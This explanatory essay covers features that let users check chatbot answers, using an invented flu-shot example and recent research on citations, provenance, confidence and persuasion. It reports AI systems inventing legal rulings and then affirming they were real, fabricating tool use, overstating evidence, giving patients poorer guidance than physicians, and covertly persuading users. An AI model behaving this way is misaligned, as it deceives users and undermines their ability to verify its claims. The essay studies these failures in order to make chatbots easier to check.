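Suppose a patient who has read the neighbor's post asks a chatbot whether the flu shot gives people the flu. She adds that the county hospital admitted 100 people with flu last winter and that 60 of them had gotten the shot. The chatbot answers:

> No. The flu shot contains no live virus, so it can't give you the flu, although it can cause a mild fever and aches. About 80% of your town's 50,000 residents had gotten the shot, so it isn't surprising that most of the patients had too. Unvaccinated residents were almost three times as likely to end up in the hospital.

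The patient can't tell from reading this answer whether it is right, because a wrong one could sound just as confident. To judge it, she needs features that let her check, weigh or contest the system's output, called epistemic affordances. The table adds six of them to this invented answer, one at a time.

| Feature | What the patient sees | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Links to supporting passages | "No live virus" opens a sentence on a health agency's website, and "80%" opens a line in a county report | Read the evidence without having to search for it |
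| Marks showing where each claim came from | Retrieved: no live virus, 80%. Told by you: 60 of 100 patients. Inferred: almost three times. From the model's memory: fever and aches | Notice that the comparison depends on hospital figures that nobody has checked |
| Calibrated confidence | Nearly certain about the virus, less sure about the comparison | Decide what to check first |
| Best opposing evidence | Vaccinated and unvaccinated residents may differ in age and health | Avoid treating the comparison as a measure of how well the shot works |
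| Record of tool use | Two searches, two pages opened and one calculation: 60 of 40,000 against 40 of 10,000 | Redo the arithmetic |
| A way to contest a claim | A button next to each claim that reopens it | Report an error and see what changes |

Suppose she opens the county report and finds that the 80% refers only to residents over 65, and that the figure for all residents is 50%. Using 50%, the hospital admitted 60 of 25,000 vaccinated people (2.4 per 1,000) and 40 of 25,000 unvaccinated people (1.6 per 1,000). Vaccinated people now have the higher rate, reversing the earlier comparison. This doesn't show that the shot does harm, because older people are more likely both to get it and to need a hospital. The claim about live virus is unaffected. Without the link, she would have had no reason to question the 80%.

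### What researchers ask of AI systems

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that an AI system deserves trust as a source of knowledge if it has three properties: competence, falsifiability and virtuous behavior. Besides recalling facts, a competent system can tell established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, keep up with new information, and explain why experts disagree.

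Falsifiability means that the system presents its claims so that people can prove them wrong. On request, it should provide a "justificatory audit trail" with the evidence and tools it used and its criteria for choosing sources. It should also state when its conclusion would no longer hold. In the patient's case, unvaccinated residents had the higher admission rate only if more than 60% of the town had gotten the shot. At exactly 60%, both groups would have had two admissions per 1,000 people.

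Virtuous behavior includes being truthful, being honest about the limits of one's knowledge and being willing to revise one's beliefs. Marchal and colleagues ask only that an AI system reliably behave this way, and don't assume that it has beliefs or intentions.

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, start from the user's situation. Imagine two patients who both accept a correct answer, one because she examined the evidence and the other because the chatbot sounded sure. A test that counts correct decisions would score them equally, but only the patient who examined the evidence had good grounds for relying on the answer. The framework has three conditions for such grounds:

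- Epistemic humility requires a system to point out its limits, tell the user what to do about them and not drop the warning when the user asks for reassurance. ChatGPT failed at this in *Mata v. Avianca*, a US court case in which two lawyers cited rulings that it had invented. When one of them asked whether the rulings were real, ChatGPT said they were.
- Epistemic access requires that users can see which evidence supports a claim, find out why the system chose it and challenge the result. A genuine citation isn't enough. In a test of three legal research tools, between 17% and 33% of queries produced hallucinations, including real cases that didn't support the point.
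- Resistance to epistemic injustice requires a system not to discount people's knowledge or needs because of who they are. In a benchmark called IatroBench, models gave more complete guidance when a clinical question seemed to come from a physician than when a patient asked about the same facts.

Karnatak and colleagues argue that a system can't make up for failing one condition by doing well on another. A chatbot that shows all its sources but overstates its confidence still fails. They don't say how much of each condition is enough, and that will be hard to settle. For example, a system that often declines to answer may be humble but look useless. AVA-AI, a tool for policy professionals, declined 40% to 70% of questions when it had only about 50 reports to draw on, and users took this as a sign of limited ability. After the collection grew to more than 4,000 reports, it declined fewer than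 10%, and users began to see a refusal as a judgment about the evidence.

### The history of a claim

Marks such as "retrieved" and "told by you" also record provenance, but for each claim rather than for the whole text. A content credential could show that a chatbot wrote the answer about the flu shot, but not that the number of vaccinated patients came from the patient herself, the vaccination rate from a county report and the comparison from a calculation. The pharmacist could give the same details about a post she had typed by hand. Readers who know where a claim came from know where to look for evidence, though the source alone doesn't prove the claim.

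Chatbots would probably help readers decide what to check by marking claims that none of the pages they found support. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) compared chatbots' claims with the pages they had found. The unsupported claims, which may have come from the model's memory, were less factual than the others. ChatGPT's claims were almost as factual when supported by a page it had found but not cited as when supported by a cited page. A missing citation is therefore a weaker warning than a lack of support in any page the chatbot found, but readers can't tell which uncited claims lack support unless the chatbot marks them.

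Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, limits how firmly a chatbot may state a claim, based on the claim's origin. The software estimates its confidence from 0 to 1 and looks up the wording, such as a mild or strong hedge, in a fixed table.

| Origin of the claim | Below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.75 | 0.75 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's memory | Decline to answer | Strong hedge | Plain statement |
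| Retrieved document | Strong hedge | Mild hedge | Plain statement |
| Inference | Decline to answer | Strong hedge | Mild hedge |
| Told by the user | Strong hedge | Mild hedge | Mild hedge |

Under these rules, the chatbot could state plainly that the shot contains no live virus. It would have to hedge the comparison of admission rates because that comparison is its own inference. Hedging is reasonable here because the comparison depends on unchecked figures, but the chatbot would also have to hedge an inference that follows with certainty from well-established facts.

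The rules depend on the confidence estimates behind them, and those were poor in Cochinescu's test. The test used a very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 60 facts. When the software based its confidence on the probability the model assigned to its own words, a correct answer had only about a 41% chance of getting more confident wording than a wrong one, below the 50% expected by chance. When the software asked the model the same question several times and measured how often the answers agreed, the figure rose to 66%. Cochinescu reports that the original design missed its targets for matching wording to accuracy and for the benefit of tracking origins. No people took part, so the test can't show whether such wording helps readers.

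A model could also give a false source for a claim. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a record that the model can't forge. The software around the model carries out each search or calculation and signs a receipt with a secret key. It then compares the model's claims with the receipts and shows the user which claims come directly from a tool, which are inferences and which have no basis in the record. In 1,800 constructed scenarios, the system caught 94% of references to tools that the model never used and 88% of misreported counts. The researchers inserted these errors deliberately, so natural ones may be harder to catch. A receipt shows that the chatbot opened a page and what the page contained, but not whether the page is right.

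### Do the cited pages support the claims?

Links help only if the linked page supports the claim, and often it doesn't. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with citations, then checked whether each link worked and whether the page was relevant and supported the claim. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the claims. A patient who opened a link only to check that it led to a page about flu shots would usually be reassured, even if the page didn't support the answer.

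More searching made the citations worse. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many pages.

These figures may be too pessimistic because an AI judge counted uncertain cases as failures. The method also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, even if it belonged only to the last one. Other tests give different results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes one in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research tool to 94% for Claude with search, and another in which the best system scored only 65% on citation quality. The results depend on the questions and on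 how strictly the judge checks the cited page, so no single percentage applies to chatbots in general.

A claim can match its cited page and still overstate the evidence as a whole. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this "smoothing". They took the main conclusions from reports by seven AI systems. For each conclusion, one AI agent searched the cited documents for support, while another searched for anything that limited or contradicted it. An AI judge then scored how well the conclusion reflected all this evidence. It found material smoothing in about a quarter of the conclusions by OpenAI's GPT Sol 5.6, about half of those by Claude Opus 5.5 and at least 85% of those by Gemini Deep Research.

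Showing the best opposing evidence could reveal this problem, while a link to one supporting passage would not and might even hide it. The skeptic agent found its evidence in documents that the systems had already cited, so a chatbot could run the same search before answering and show the user the strongest result. The patient, for example, might see the county report's warning that vaccinated residents are older on average. Researchers would still have to test whether readers give such evidence the right weight, because on a settled question, a weak objection placed next to strong evidence could make the two look equal.

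### Do readers open the sources?

Most people don't click on the sources that AI summaries cite. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* reports on the browsing records of 900 American adults in March 2025. Google showed an AI summary for 18% of their searches, and people clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on ordinary results in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% without one. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked less when there was a summary even after accounting for features of the searches, although observational data can't prove that the summaries were the cause. Many of the searches were probably about things that weren't worth checking, so the 1% may understate how often people check an answer about their health.

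But people also rarely check sources when their task is to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The rates at which students clicked on or hovered over references were below 25% for every chatbot. The students mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, even for chatbots with poor references. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) compared several ways of displaying sources. With every design, people opened the full text less than once per round of conversation.

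People say they are more careful than this. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 Americans who use AI at least monthly. About 95% said they verified chatbots' answers some of the time, and reviewing the sources was one of the most common methods. In interviews, people asked for excerpts from the source next to the claim, because they didn't always have time to open a page. An excerpt would save the patient a click, but the chatbot would have to copy it word for word, since a paraphrase could contain the same mistake as the answer.

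### Citations can raise trust without being right

A feature improves judgment only if it raises trust in right answers more than in wrong ones. Ordinary links seem to fail this test. In Li and Aral's *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a representative sample of 4,927 Americans rated AI-generated search results on topics such as inflation and vaccines. Adding links made people trust the results more, and the increase was just as large when the links were broken or invented. Readers therefore gave credit for evidence that didn't exist, but the experiment doesn't show that links make people believe false statements, because the text was the same whether or not the links were valid.

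In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) similarly found that citations made answers seem more trustworthy to people using Microsoft's Copilot, but the 20 participants felt no need to check the citations. When they did check an answer, they often went to the same sources as Copilot, which would not reveal an error in those sources.

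Simply counting citations is a poor way to evaluate a chatbot. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), researchers told six models to cite their sources, and the models did so in 85% to 98% of their answers. Grok 4 reached 88%, although Grok rarely names its sources when it replies to users on X. Chatbots can evidently cite sources much more often than they do by default, but the researchers warn that citations can create an illusion of evidence.

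More specific links have produced a better result. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a chatbot that analyzes data. When users moved the cursor over a claim, they saw the analysis steps behind it and their results. With these links, people tended to rate the chatbot's claims as more accurate than without any explanation if it made no mistakes. They appeared to rate incorrect claims as less accurate if it sometimes made mistakes. One likely reason is that the evidence was short, specific to the claim and visible without leaving the page. A medical claim may rest on a long article that the patient can't evaluate, so the result may not apply to the first sentence of her answer. It is more relevant to the last sentence, where she could see the calculation.

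### Does stated confidence help?

A chatbot is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. To help people decide which claims to check, its confidence also has to be higher for true claims than for false ones. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time and always says "90% sure" is perfectly calibrated, but people can't use that number to tell which claims are more likely to be wrong.

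Warren and colleagues ran an experiment with 5,151 Americans to test how people respond to a chatbot's stated confidence. Each person saw a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, including one that recommended starting the drug at 500 milligrams twice a day instead of 100. Some screenshots also showed high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

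Participants were poor at spotting the errors. Those who saw a confidence indicator gave correct answers an average accuracy rating of 3.77 out of 5 and wrong ones 3.62. The effect of confidence was almost the same size, with answers averaging 3.77 when the indicator showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. The two effects didn't significantly depend on each other, so they can be added. The gap between right and wrong answers would double from about 0.15 to 0.30 points if a chatbot showed high confidence only when it was right, and would disappear if it did so only when it was wrong. Even the larger gap is less than a tenth of the scale, so a good confidence indicator would help only a little.

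People also disagreed about what the numbers meant. In the interviews, some thought a percentage was the probability that the answer was right, and others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One participant took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. "I'm 85% sure that your town's vaccination rate was 80%" would be clearer than a label reading "85%" under the whole answer.

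Other experiments suggest that displays of uncertainty, like AI labels, can make people more doubtful without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Li and Aral found that colored highlighting of uncertain passages lowered trust, even when the display also highlighted high-confidence passages. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw no uncertainty estimate rated their confidence in their own final answers at 4.25 out of 5. The rating was 4.09 among those who saw a single estimate for the whole response and 3.96 among those who saw estimates for relations within the response. The drop did not depend significantly on whether the AI was right.

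### Correcting an answer

The chatbot should change its answer when the patient points out that the 80% applies only to older residents. But if it accepted every correction, the neighbor could also get it to agree that the shot contains live virus. Cochinescu proposes that the chatbot accept a correction only if its confidence in the original claim was below 0.75 or a retrieved document supports the correction. Otherwise, it would keep the claim and record the disagreement. The county report would support the patient's correction, but no document would support the neighbor's unless the search also turned up an unreliable website.

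In the test with the small model, the software accepted only 15% of false corrections to claims it held, but only 44% of true ones. The rule also has a gap, because a user can overturn any claim the software holds with low confidence, even if a document contradicts the user.

The software keeps a reliable log of changes to its claims and displays an apology only when it has recorded one, but the log doesn't show that the new version is true. A correction made in one conversation helps only that user unless the developer reviews it and fixes the problem for others. If only one reader in a hundred opens a source, a shared way to report errors could let the other 99 benefit from that reader's work.

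### What do developers promise?

OpenAI and Anthropic both include honesty in their published rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) lists honesty and transparency among its five values. Under versions of the Model Spec from 2025, models were supposed to use reliable sources for factual questions and express uncertainty when it could affect what the user does.

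In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them to express calibrated uncertainty and acknowledge what they don't know. It also tells them to influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as sharing evidence and giving sound arguments, and to protect users' ability to think for themselves.

These rules describe how a model should behave, and a model can break them without the user noticing. A commitment to honesty forbids inventing a source, but it doesn't guarantee that the chatbot will show the patient an excerpt for every claim, label the facts it recalled from memory or list its searches. She would need such features to check whether the chatbot had followed its developer's rules.

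### Could these features make a wrong answer more convincing?

Search engines return a list of documents that the user has to compare. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that a chatbot, by combining documents into one fluent answer, gives people "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment". The Pew data fit this concern. People ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one, though some of them may have found what they needed.

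*The Epistemic Suite* (Kelly, 2025) argues that adding sources and explanations can make an answer harder to judge, because they make it look more official even if the sources are irrelevant. A model's explanation of its reasoning may also be plausible but have little to do with how it produced the answer. Kelly therefore wants people to examine how an answer was produced, including the prompt, the training data and the system's settings, before they ask whether it is true.

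This objection is strong against explanations the model writes about itself, but weaker against records other software keeps, such as Basu's receipts, and passages a reader can open on someone else's website. Kelly's order of work is also too demanding for most readers. The patient can't inspect a chatbot's training data, and she doesn't need to if a health agency's page confirms that the shot contains no live virus.

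A chatbot that explains well can also be very persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared open and hidden persuasion in an experiment with 3,160 people. Over eight weeks, a chatbot that covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up moved their opinions by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 21 points.

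The small effect of hidden persuasion is reassuring, at least for that policy. But an answer that gives reasons, cites evidence and responds to objections is more like the open conversation than the hidden one. Those features help when the answer is right, as when a chatbot convinces the patient that the shot can't give her the flu, but they could also make her more likely to believe a wrong answer.

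Asking the chatbot for the best opposing evidence offers only partial protection, because it could choose a weak objection and refute it, either to make its answer more persuasive or because it misunderstood the argument. A separate system with no access to the original answer's reasoning could search for objections instead, though a second copy of the same model might miss the same ones. A link to the county report protects the patient better, because she can read there that the 80% applies only to residents over 65.
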